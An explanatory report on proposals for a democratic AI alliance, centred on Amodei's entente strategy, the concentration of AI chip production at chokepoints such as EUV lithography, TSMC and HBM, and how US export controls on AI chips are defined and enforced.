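# Democratic AI alliances and control of the chip supply chain

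## What is a democratic AI alliance, and why are chips at its centre?

A democratic AI alliance is a proposed arrangement in which democracies would jointly control the technology behind advanced artificial intelligence (AI), share it among themselves and withhold it from rivals, above all China. No treaty has created one. The idea appears in essays, think-tank papers and bills before the US Congress, and governments have put parts of it into practice, most visibly in US restrictions on selling AI chips to China. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, has set out one of the most detailed public versions. Chips are central to the idea because advanced AI needs enormous numbers of them, and only a few companies, most of them in the United States and allied countries, can make the best ones.

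### Basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In 2026 these include Anthropic's Claude models and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Developers train such a model by using computers to process huge amounts of text, code and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it performs well.

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The regulatory framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and also exceed a threshold for revenue or research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A single chip performing 10^15 operations per second would take about 317 years to reach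 that total, while ten thousand such chips would take less than twelve days.

Developers buy AI chips, also called accelerators, by the tens of thousands and install them in data centres. An AI chip is a processor built to do the arithmetic of AI models quickly, such as the H200 from the American company Nvidia. Developers need the chips both to train models and to serve customers, since every answer a model gives uses computing power.

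An export control is a legal requirement to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. Export controls are most effective at a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that they, or their governments, can block others' access.

### The chain of claims

The argument for an alliance joins four claims:

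1. Compute largely determines how capable an AI model is.
2. Capability brings economic and military power.
3. A few democracies control the supply of compute.
4. By acting together, those democracies can decide who leads in AI and on what terms.

AI models improve predictably as developers add data and computing power, or "compute", a pattern researchers describe with scaling laws. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, claims that most past gains in capability came simply from using more compute. It also argues that clever engineering can't make up for missing chips, because better algorithms multiply the value of compute and finding them takes experiments that themselves use compute.

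China is a difficult case for the claim that access to chips determines who leads in AI. Anthropic cites an analysis that expects the Chinese chipmaker Huawei to produce only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing performance in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Anthropic puts American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. Part of the explanation is that Chinese laboratories do not depend on Huawei alone. Anthropic adds that they have excellent researchers, exploit loopholes in the export controls and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This may well be right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because its defenders can attribute any strong Chinese model to evasion.

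*Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, relies mainly on a thought experiment to argue that more capable AI would give a country more power. He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", millions of copies of a model that outperforms the best human experts. A government with 100 million such geniuses could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and so on. He suggests, by analogy rather than measurement, that a country three years behind might resemble medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. Anthropic offers something closer to evidence in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to selected partners in April 2026, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built it first, Beijing would have had the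 first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

Other analysts doubt that having the best model brings so large an advantage. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, from the American research organisation RAND, argues that countries gain by putting AI to wide use over the long term, rather than by racing to a single breakthrough. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies continued dependence on foreign resources, slow adoption and social strain at home as the main obstacles to turning an AI lead into geopolitical dominance. Anthropic ranks model capability first, but concedes that China could make up for less capable models if it adopted AI faster and sold it more cheaply around the world.

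Anthropic credits the world's most advanced chips to companies including Nvidia, AMD and Micron in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, and it also names Japan as a contributor. Several layers of the AI supply chain each depend on one or two suppliers with no near-term substitute, according to *The Great AI Game* from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip). No single country controls all of these layers. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) treats allies as an American advantage because they control key inputs, can open or close their own markets to AI products and help to shape technical standards.

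These countries might be able to determine who leads in AI if they act together. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, and it cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector if Washington restricted access further. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, expects the nation that leads in deploying compute worldwide to gain leverage over the norms for its use. But this strategy works only if the suppliers keep cooperating, because one defector at a chokepoint can undo the work of the rest, and if China fails to build substitutes in time. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), puts China several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity and expects the decisive period for AI to fall within those years. If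 powerful AI takes much longer to arrive, the same controls would achieve much less.

Advocates concentrate on chips rather than the other ingredients of AI because governments can control access to them. Anthropic grants that China has talented researchers, plenty of data and abundant cheap energy, none of which a foreign government can cut off. Chips are scarce, physical and made by companies under allied jurisdiction. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. This claim is about what governments can control, so it is narrower than a claim that only chips matter.

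### Amodei's proposal

Amodei first set out his proposal in full in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. He called the proposal an "entente strategy" and credited the phrase to a forthcoming RAND paper. He saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy automatically, and noted that it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance, both useful to autocrats. He therefore argued that democracies would have to secure an advantage deliberately.

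Amodei presented the strategy as his "current guess" at the best approach. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use the resulting lead to achieve military superiority (the stick) and to offer more and more countries a share in AI's benefits in return for their support (the carrot), somewhat as the United States offered civilian nuclear technology under its Atoms for Peace programme in the 1950s. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated, until they were better off accepting the same bargain and giving up competing. Amodei called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union dissolved.

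Over the next fifteen months Amodei argued hardest for the part about chips. Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that performed nearly as well as American ones at lower cost, and many observers took this as proof that export controls had failed. Amodei drew the opposite conclusion and said the controls were meant to keep democratic nations at the forefront. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he called chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI" and compared selling them to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

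In the same essay, Amodei wrote that he feared an authoritarian lead mainly because autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and AI systems might not refuse as people sometimes do. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest threat of this kind and democracies with advanced AI second, ahead of undemocratic countries with large data centres and AI companies such as his own. He argued that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them resemble their adversaries.

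*Policy on the AI Exponential* turned the strategy into a programme for a coalition, with six operating goals:

- Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries. Amodei named two bills then pending in Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a good first step.
- They would coordinate their policies on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, so that companies could comply with compatible standards, and their police and intelligence services would cooperate against misuse.
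- They would spread AI's benefits through trade and regulation, for example by harmonising the approval of new medicines, and could help to bring those benefits to developing countries.
- They would defend one another, and produce enough AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and classified compute to do so.
- They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. For the United States, Amodei proposed a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, among other measures.
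- They would coordinate economic support if AI destroyed jobs, since an employment crisis in one country can spread to others.

Each nation would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and then admit countries "less naturally aligned" that met its standards, ideally until the whole world had joined. This version would place more demands on its members than the entente of 2024. It leaves open who would judge whether a country met the standards, and what would happen if a founding member stopped meeting them.

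Critics have attacked both versions. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark calls the entente fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* criticizes the later plan because it writes rules without the countries that would have to follow them.

### Amodei's commercial interest

Amodei runs a company that stands to gain from much of this. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, counting stock options and similar securities. Under the structure in the company's filing, he and his six co-founders would together control 50.1 per cent of shareholders' votes on general matters, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing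 Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). The company also disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Controls that keep chips from Chinese laboratories weaken Anthropic's competitors, and free trade in chips among allies protects the supply it depends on. Its backers have their own interests too. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*, lists Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC among the main investors in the offering.

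Some of Anthropic's conduct is harder to explain by self-interest. It has turned away customers since September 2025 by refusing service to any company with majority Chinese ownership, as Chhabra told the Senate, and Amodei has asked for binding regulation of firms like his. He also does not represent the American government. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Amodei's interest does not make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to look for independent evidence for his factual claims, particularly that compute decides capability, because Anthropic is both a leading expert and an interested party on that question.

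### Denial, secure supply and common rules

Advocates of an alliance often run together three aims that call for different members and different policies.

Denial means keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from rivals. It requires agreement from every country that controls a given chokepoint, but from few others. The countries that restrict exports also lose sales. Secure supply means alliance members can count on getting chips, even in a crisis. This requires factories, materials, energy and a promise not to cut one another off. A country could pursue secure supply without denying anything to China. Common rules are shared requirements for testing AI models, handling dangerous capabilities or limiting surveillance. They depend more on regulators than on customs officers, and they generally work better when more countries adopt them, including rivals.

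Amodei's goal for the supply chain combines the first two aims, secure supply and denial, and he hopes that access to chips will draw countries into accepting the rules. The aims can also conflict. A chip supplier may welcome secure supply but resist denial because China is a large customer. A government that wants China in a safety agreement may find that denial makes negotiations harder, although Anthropic holds that such talks go best when the United States has a large lead. "Setting the rules" can mean that members negotiate standards and bind themselves to them, as in Amodei's six goals, or that whoever builds the best systems shapes everyone's practice by default. CNAS is closer to the second meaning, under which a country could gain influence without accepting any obligations.

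### Facts, values and the word "democratic"

Most steps in the argument are factual claims. Researchers can compare models whose training compute they know and identify who makes which chips. Whether more capable AI gives a country more power is also a factual question, but nobody can yet test the strong form of that claim because no country has AI of the kind Amodei describes. The evidence so far concerns narrower effects, such as cyberattacks. The claim that allies can decide the outcome is a forecast about politics as much as technology. Anthropic forecasts a lead of one to two years by 2028 if Washington acts, which observers can at least check later.

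The phrase "on what terms" involves value judgements. Anthropic believes that elected governments should be responsible for the norms of AI, which no experiment could confirm or refute. Nor could an experiment settle how much economic loss or added risk of conflict with China a democratic lead is worth, or whether a small group of states may rightly set conditions for the rest. Some arguments combine factual claims with value judgements. For example, the claim that AI would free autocrats from their dependence on human enforcers is a prediction, while the belief that preventing this should outrank other goals is a moral position. A reader could accept every factual claim and still prefer rules negotiated with China, or could want democracies to lead but doubt that withholding chips will achieve it.

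The word "democratic" fits the proposal better than it fits existing coalitions. Denying chips to rivals and securing supply depend on whoever owns the factories, minerals, energy and capital, whether or not the owners are democracies. Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains launched in December 2025, includes Gulf monarchies. Even Amodei's plan would eventually admit non-democracies that met its standards.

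## Which countries control which steps of AI chip production?

Chip companies have specialised over several decades, and each step of production is now concentrated in a few places. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, a study of the coalition, counts more than 50 points in the supply chain where one region holds over 65 per cent of the world market. The dominant region differs from point to point, so an advanced AI chip depends on companies in at least half a dozen countries.

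Nvidia's Rubin, the successor to its Blackwell chips, is a useful example. One Rubin package holds two large processor dies (single pieces of patterned silicon) and eight stacks of HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM sits beside the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy.

### Design and design software

Nvidia owns no chip factories. Its engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and specialised software turns that code into a layout of hundreds of billions of transistors and the wires between them. The software also simulates the chip to check whether signals will arrive on time and whether any parts will overheat, because a mistake found only after manufacturing can cause months of delay.

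American companies such as Nvidia and AMD dominate chip design, according to Elcano. An analyst at KB Securities expects three American companies to account for most of the world's HBM demand in 2027, with Nvidia at 38 per cent, Google at 37 per cent and AMD at 13 per cent, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix face AI memory doubts despite record profits* reported. These figures are only a rough guide to the companies' relative weight in chip design, since some designs use more memory than others.

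Most chip design software comes from Synopsys and Cadence in the United States and from Siemens of Germany, which entered the business by buying an American company. Chip designers find it hard to switch suppliers because factories certify particular tools for each new manufacturing process.

### EUV lithography

A chip factory, or fab, builds the layout in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre. International Business Times' *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026) reports that the Dutch company ASML is still the only maker of these machines.

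EUV light is very hard to make. A laser hits droplets of molten tin and heats them to about 40 times the temperature of the sun's surface, so they emit a burst of EUV light. ASML's *Our business strategy* says the company's latest machines repeat this 60,000 times a second. Almost all materials, including air and glass, absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 precisely engineered layers.

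Two German companies are essential to these machines. Carl Zeiss SMT makes the mirrors and is ASML's only supplier of optics, according to longform.social's reading of ASML's annual report. Trumpf makes the lasers. heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) notes that ASML can raise production only gradually because it depends so heavily on suppliers like these. ASML has 5,100 suppliers in all, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Its own subsidiary in San Diego makes part of the light source, which also gives the United States direct leverage over the machines.

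ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 EUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

### Other machines and materials

Lithography only prints the pattern for each layer of a chip. Deposition machines lay down films that may be a few atoms thick, and etching machines cut the printed pattern into them. Inspection machines then check for faults a few nanometres wide. A fab repeats this cycle many times, and an error in one layer can ruin all the work that follows.

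Applied Materials and Lam Research lead in deposition and etching, and KLA leads in inspection. All three are American. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes in deposition and etching and makes most of the machines that apply and develop the light-sensitive coating. A combined market share would mean little, because each company leads in different machines and a fab needs all of them.

The wafers start as extremely pure silicon. Manufacturers melt it, draw out a single large crystal, slice it into discs 30 centimetres across and polish them until they are almost perfectly flat. The largest makers, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, are both Japanese, and they have competitors in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea.

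Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, is another Japanese speciality, made by companies such as JSR and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo. An EUV resist has to react to very little light and still leave sharp edges. Fabs tune their processes to a particular resist, so they need months of testing before they can use even a chemically similar one. According to Elcano, Japan leads in ultra-pure materials generally.

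### Fabrication at TSMC

Nvidia sends Rubin's design to TSMC in Taiwan, a foundry, meaning a company that manufactures chips designed by others. TSMC makes the processor on its 3 nm process. (Such names are labels for successive generations and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

AI chips are especially hard to manufacture because they are large. If faults fall on a wafer at random, the chance that a die has none is e^(−AD), where A is its area and D is the average number of faults per unit of area. If D is 0.1 per square centimetre, about 90 per cent of dies measuring one square centimetre, the size of a phone processor, would have no faults, compared with 45 per cent of AI dies measuring eight square centimetres. Designers add spare circuits so they can still sell some faulty dies, but a foundry with fewer faults still has a large advantage in cost and output.

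TSMC took 72.5 per cent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung of South Korea 5.9 per cent and SMIC of China 5.4 per cent, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). TSMC's lead over Samsung was smaller two quarters earlier, when they had 70.4 and 7.1 per cent, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

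These shares cover all foundry work, including simple chips for cars and household appliances, so they probably understate TSMC's position in AI processors. They also leave out chips that companies make for themselves. Intel and Samsung both put 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). TSMC therefore has no monopoly on the technology, but its rivals have yet to match its production volume for outside customers.

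### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Manufacturers thin the memory dies, stack them and connect them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. Each added layer lowers the share of stacks that work. If manufacturers attached each of twelve layers correctly 98 per cent of the time, only 78 per cent of the finished stacks would work.

Actual HBM4 yields appear to be lower than that. South Korea's SK Hynix has raised the yield across its whole process to the mid-60s per cent, according to the journalist 조 in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*. The company calls its yield the best in the industry. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* (2026) reports that stacking and connecting the dies is increasingly a limit on growth, in addition to the difficulty of improving the memory itself.

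Three companies supply nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50 per cent, Samsung's at 33 per cent and the American company Micron's at 18 per cent (the figures add up to 101 because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and Samsung 15 per cent.

TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) explains that Samsung gained partly because it was the first to pass customers' tests for HBM4, while SK Hynix had trouble synchronising the memory's signals. Samsung may have taken the lead since then. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export data to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix, according to 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*. 조 quotes other industry sources who expected SK Hynix to stay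 ahead.

The overall DRAM market is more open. The Chinese company CXMT had 9 per cent of it in the third quarter of 2026, behind Samsung (38 per cent), SK Hynix (29 per cent) and Micron (21 per cent), according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

### Advanced packaging and server assembly

In advanced packaging, a manufacturer combines processor dies and memory stacks into one device by mounting them side by side on a base with extremely fine wiring, so that data travels only a short distance. The parts expand at different rates when they heat up, which can warp the package. One bad connection may waste two costly processors and eight good memory stacks. TSMC does most of this work for Nvidia, while ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, Intel and Samsung have their own packaging technologies.

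Companies based in Taiwan and China together hold over 70 per cent of the market for outsourced packaging and testing, according to *Foundry 2.0*, an analysis for the research company IDC (Zeng, 2026). That market includes ordinary packaging, which is much easier than advanced packaging and also takes place in Malaysia, Vietnam, the Philippines and elsewhere.

Finally, assemblers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese companies with factories in several countries, build the chips into servers and racks for data centres. A standard Rubin rack contains 72 packages, and therefore 576 stacks of HBM, along with 36 central processors. Each central processor can have about 1.5 terabytes of ordinary DRAM, roughly three times as much as in the previous generation, according to 조, in *D램 시장 1년 새 5배 성장…삼성전자 1위 수성*. The assembler has to supply the rack with large amounts of power, cool it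 with liquid and test thousands of connections, which is demanding work, but many companies can do it.

### A test for a real chokepoint

A product is a chokepoint only if its supply is concentrated in a few companies, a substitute would take years to develop, and a government willing to restrict exports has legal power over the suppliers. If any of these conditions is missing, a rival can buy the product elsewhere or build its own, even if one country has a large market share.

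The table applies the test to six steps. The times are rough estimates, and they assume that the countries involved act together.

| Step | Concentration | Years to a substitute | Who has legal power? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One company | About ten | The Netherlands, Germany and the United States | Passes |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC far ahead, with Samsung and Intel behind | Five or more | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States | Passes |
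| HBM | Three companies | Two to five | South Korea and the United States | Passes for now |
| AI chip design | A few American companies lead | None, since China has its own designers | The United States, over American companies only | Fails |
| Ordinary packaging and testing | Taiwanese and Chinese companies lead | None for China | No ally, over the Chinese companies | Fails |
| Server assembly | Many companies | One or less | Divided among many countries | Fails |

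EUV lithography is the clearest example of a step that would take a newcomer years to replicate. ASML's first prototype, in 2010, produced one watt of EUV light, too little for mass production, and chipmakers did not start mass production with EUV until about 2019. A newcomer would know that the method works, which ASML did not know at first, but would also have to replace Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers. It could therefore need more or less than ten years.

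Leading-edge fabrication passes only if the allies act together, because Samsung and Intel are possible substitutes for TSMC, so Taiwan could not deny advanced chips to anyone by itself. A customer switching foundries would still need a year or more to adapt its design to the new process, and would then have to find free capacity. The estimate of five years or more applies to a country that all three companies refuse to serve. It is the least certain estimate in the table because China is already trying to make advanced chips without them.

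Controlling HBM also requires at least two governments, since South Korea has no authority over Micron's head office and the United States is home to only the smallest of the three suppliers. 조 reports that Counterpoint expects no new large memory fabs to start production until 2028, so even established companies cannot add much capacity quickly. But CXMT already makes ordinary DRAM and could learn to stack it, which makes HBM a less durable chokepoint than EUV.

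Chip design fails the test because a rival can hire engineers and design its own chips, as Huawei already does. According to Elcano, Chinese companies also deliberately build systems that work with several kinds of chip and can switch between them within months. Design software might do better on the test because it takes many years to develop, but it is also easier to copy than a lithography machine.

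*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, finds that allies generally can restrict advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on their own authority. The Netherlands did so in 2023 under an article of EU law that allows controls for public security, and Japan used a law first passed in 1949 to require licences for 23 types of equipment. But allies have weaker powers than the United States, and none has a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. CSIS concludes that missing legal powers cannot fully explain why allies restrict less than the United States does, and that enforcement capacity and political will also matter.

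### Measuring concentration in HBM

Economists often measure the first condition with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market. It runs from nearly zero, when there are many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. With Counterpoint's HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026, the calculation is:

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

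Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index (the sum of squared market shares) is above 1,800. The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is far above that threshold, though its index was 4,762 a year earlier (64² + 15² + 21²), so concentration appears to have fallen.

Calculating the index by country instead of by company changes that conclusion. SK Hynix and Samsung are both Korean, and their combined share rose from 79 per cent to 82 or 83 per cent over the year. The index by country therefore rose from about 6,700 to between 7,000 and 7,200. The shift gave HBM customers a stronger second supplier, but it also gave South Korea's government potential leverage. The index by country assigns companies to the country where they have their headquarters, so it counts Micron as American even though Micron makes much of its DRAM in Taiwan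 and Japan.

The index also doesn't measure how quickly a competitor could break a monopoly, so one that could end in six months scores 10,000, the same as ASML's. It doesn't measure spare capacity either. Customers have asked SK Hynix for more than twice as much HBM as it can supply, according to 조, so they could not replace even Micron's modest share if it disappeared. All three memory makers also buy their EUV machines from ASML, and no calculation based on HBM sales can show this shared dependence.

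The result also depends on how one defines the market. The index for foundries is above 5,300, almost all of it from TSMC's share, but that market includes both Rubin and far simpler chips that many companies could make.

### Why no country controls the whole chain

The United States comes closest to controlling every step of AI chip production. It leads in chip design, design software and several kinds of chipmaking machine, and it has Micron in memory and Intel in manufacturing. But it has no maker of EUV machines, depends on TSMC for most advanced AI processors and buys much of its photoresist from Japan. CSIS cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross international borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its final customer.

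The other countries have narrower strengths. The Netherlands could stop the supply of EUV machines, but it needs German mirrors to build them and could not produce a Rubin chip. Taiwan makes the processor with Dutch, American and Japanese equipment. South Korea makes most of the memory, though SK Hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom die of its HBM4 stacks. Many countries can therefore halt production, which is much easier than carrying it out alone. China also has some power to halt production, through raw materials.

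Rebuilding the whole chain in one country would mean duplicating thousands of specialised suppliers, many of which need worldwide sales to pay for their research. New capacity is still going mainly to the places that already lead. Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for 63 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 13 per cent for the United States, according to Tom's Hardware.

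American influence over the chain therefore depends on law and diplomacy as well as factories. The United States can apply its rules to many foreign products, but CSIS quotes a US official who admitted in 2022 that US controls would lose their effect over time if other countries did not join.

### Which steps limit output now

The steps that limit chip output are not always the chokepoints. In late 2026 the main limits on AI chip output are leading-edge fabrication, HBM and the packaging that HBM requires. TrendForce reports that TSMC's 3 nm, 4 nm and 5 nm lines had no free capacity in the second quarter. Samsung has sold nearly all the HBM it will make in 2027, and SK Hynix has committed more than half its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 to long-term contracts, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

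Making more HBM means making less ordinary DRAM for servers and personal computers, because both come from the same production lines, as Jishnu and Ansari (2026) explain in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*. World DRAM revenue rose 369 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments, measured in bits, grew only about 4 per cent, according to the Counterpoint figures that 조 reports. Prices of ordinary DRAM have risen so quickly that manufacturers may now choose to make it instead of HBM. When its HBM4 ran late, SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary memory.

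Lithography is likely to become a tighter limit from 2027. ASML plans to build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025. In July it promised to raise capacity by 30 per cent in each of the next two years (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026, *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*), which would allow roughly 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October ASML no longer expected this to satisfy demand. A new model due in early 2027 will help a little, since it can process up to 260 wafers an hour instead of 230.

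These shortages could end sooner than the order books suggest. Shares in Samsung and SK Hynix have fallen to about half their peaks because investors fear a glut, and both companies say the volumes in their contracts can change with customers' needs and business conditions. If AI companies cut their spending, fabs and memory makers could quickly have spare capacity, but ASML would still be the only company selling EUV machines.

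## How do export controls on AI chips work?

The United States restricts exports of AI chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations require sellers to get a licence to sell AI chips to China, rather than banning the sales outright. BIS can make licences nearly impossible or fairly easy to get without changing which chips it controls, and it has done both since October 2022.

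### From rule to shipment

Suppose a company wants to sell servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips to a customer in Asia. It first looks for the servers and chips on the Commerce Control List, which gives each type of controlled item a code. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. A chip falls under 3A090 if its performance exceeds certain thresholds, which the seller can check against the manufacturer's specifications.

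Next, the seller checks the destination. The regulations sort countries into groups, and the strictest rules for AI chips apply to Macau and Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

The seller also has to find out who will own and use the chips. Since 17 November 2023, sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of these places have needed a licence, wherever the company operates, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A sale to a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba therefore needs a licence, as a sale to its parent in Hangzhou would. Sales for certain military uses, or to companies on a US blacklist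 called the Entity List, can also need a licence.

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies to BIS and names the buyer, the quantity and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State. Under a "presumption of denial", the reviewers refuse unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each application on its merits. A licence can limit quantities, require reports or forbid resale.

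Enforcement is difficult because it mostly happens after the chips have left. BIS stations export-control officers at embassies to visit buyers and check that the chips are still there. According to Mint, it had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025, expects to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress provides the money. Inspections can also fail. In December 2025 an officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia to verify a company's Nvidia servers. According to a US indictment, the company had already sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China, and it showed the officer dummy servers with stickers peeled from the real ones. The case is still in court. Violators risk fines, criminal charges and a place on the Entity List.

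### How BIS measures a chip

BIS uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to represent each number. A chip can usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length makes the two speeds comparable. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a total counts as two operations.

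A limit based on TPP alone would be easy to evade, because a company could connect four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each instead of using one with a TPP of 16,000. BIS therefore also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's dies, counting only those made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Splitting a powerful chip into smaller ones lowers the TPP of each but hardly changes the performance density.

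BIS introduced the present thresholds in October 2023. It divides controlled chips into two classes with slightly different rules, but together the thresholds cover a data-centre chip if it meets any of these conditions:

- its TPP is at least 4,800
- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its performance density is at least 1.6
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 3.2

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when these thresholds appeared, exceeds all of them by a wide margin. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the fastest H100, but this assumes that the chip can skip half the arithmetic because many of the numbers are zero. BIS counts the speed without this shortcut, 1,979 trillion operations per second.

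Nvidia then made the H20 for China. According to specifications that circulated at its release, the chip is a slowed-down version built on a die of the same size.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 1,979 trillion | 296 trillion |
| TPP | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 |
| Die area | 814 mm² | 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 |
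| Covered by the 2023 thresholds? | Yes | No |

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) is 32 points below the threshold of 2,400. Because its performance density is above 1.6, it would have needed a licence if its TPP had been 1.4 per cent higher.

The thresholds also don't cover memory. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing performance, but it has more high-bandwidth memory (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and can read it faster. This makes the H20 good for running large models, though poor for training them, because chips have to read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly as they generate text.

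### Chips made outside the United States

Many of the chips that TSMC makes for Nvidia never enter the United States, so an ordinary export control would not apply to them. The foreign direct product rule extends export controls to them by treating some goods made abroad as if they were American.

The rule can apply to an AI chip if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as chip design software. It can also apply if the factory that made the chip, or a major piece of equipment in it, is the direct product of American technology. Every advanced chip factory outside China uses American machines, so almost any advanced AI chip meets one of these conditions. A Taiwanese company that ships such a chip from Taiwan to China therefore needs permission from the US government.

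An AI chip covered by the regulations remains subject to them after a foreign company builds it into a circuit board or server, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. BIS has several foreign direct product rules for different goods and buyers. It used one against Huawei in 2020, created one for advanced computing in October 2022 and added others in December 2024, partly to cover chipmaking equipment.

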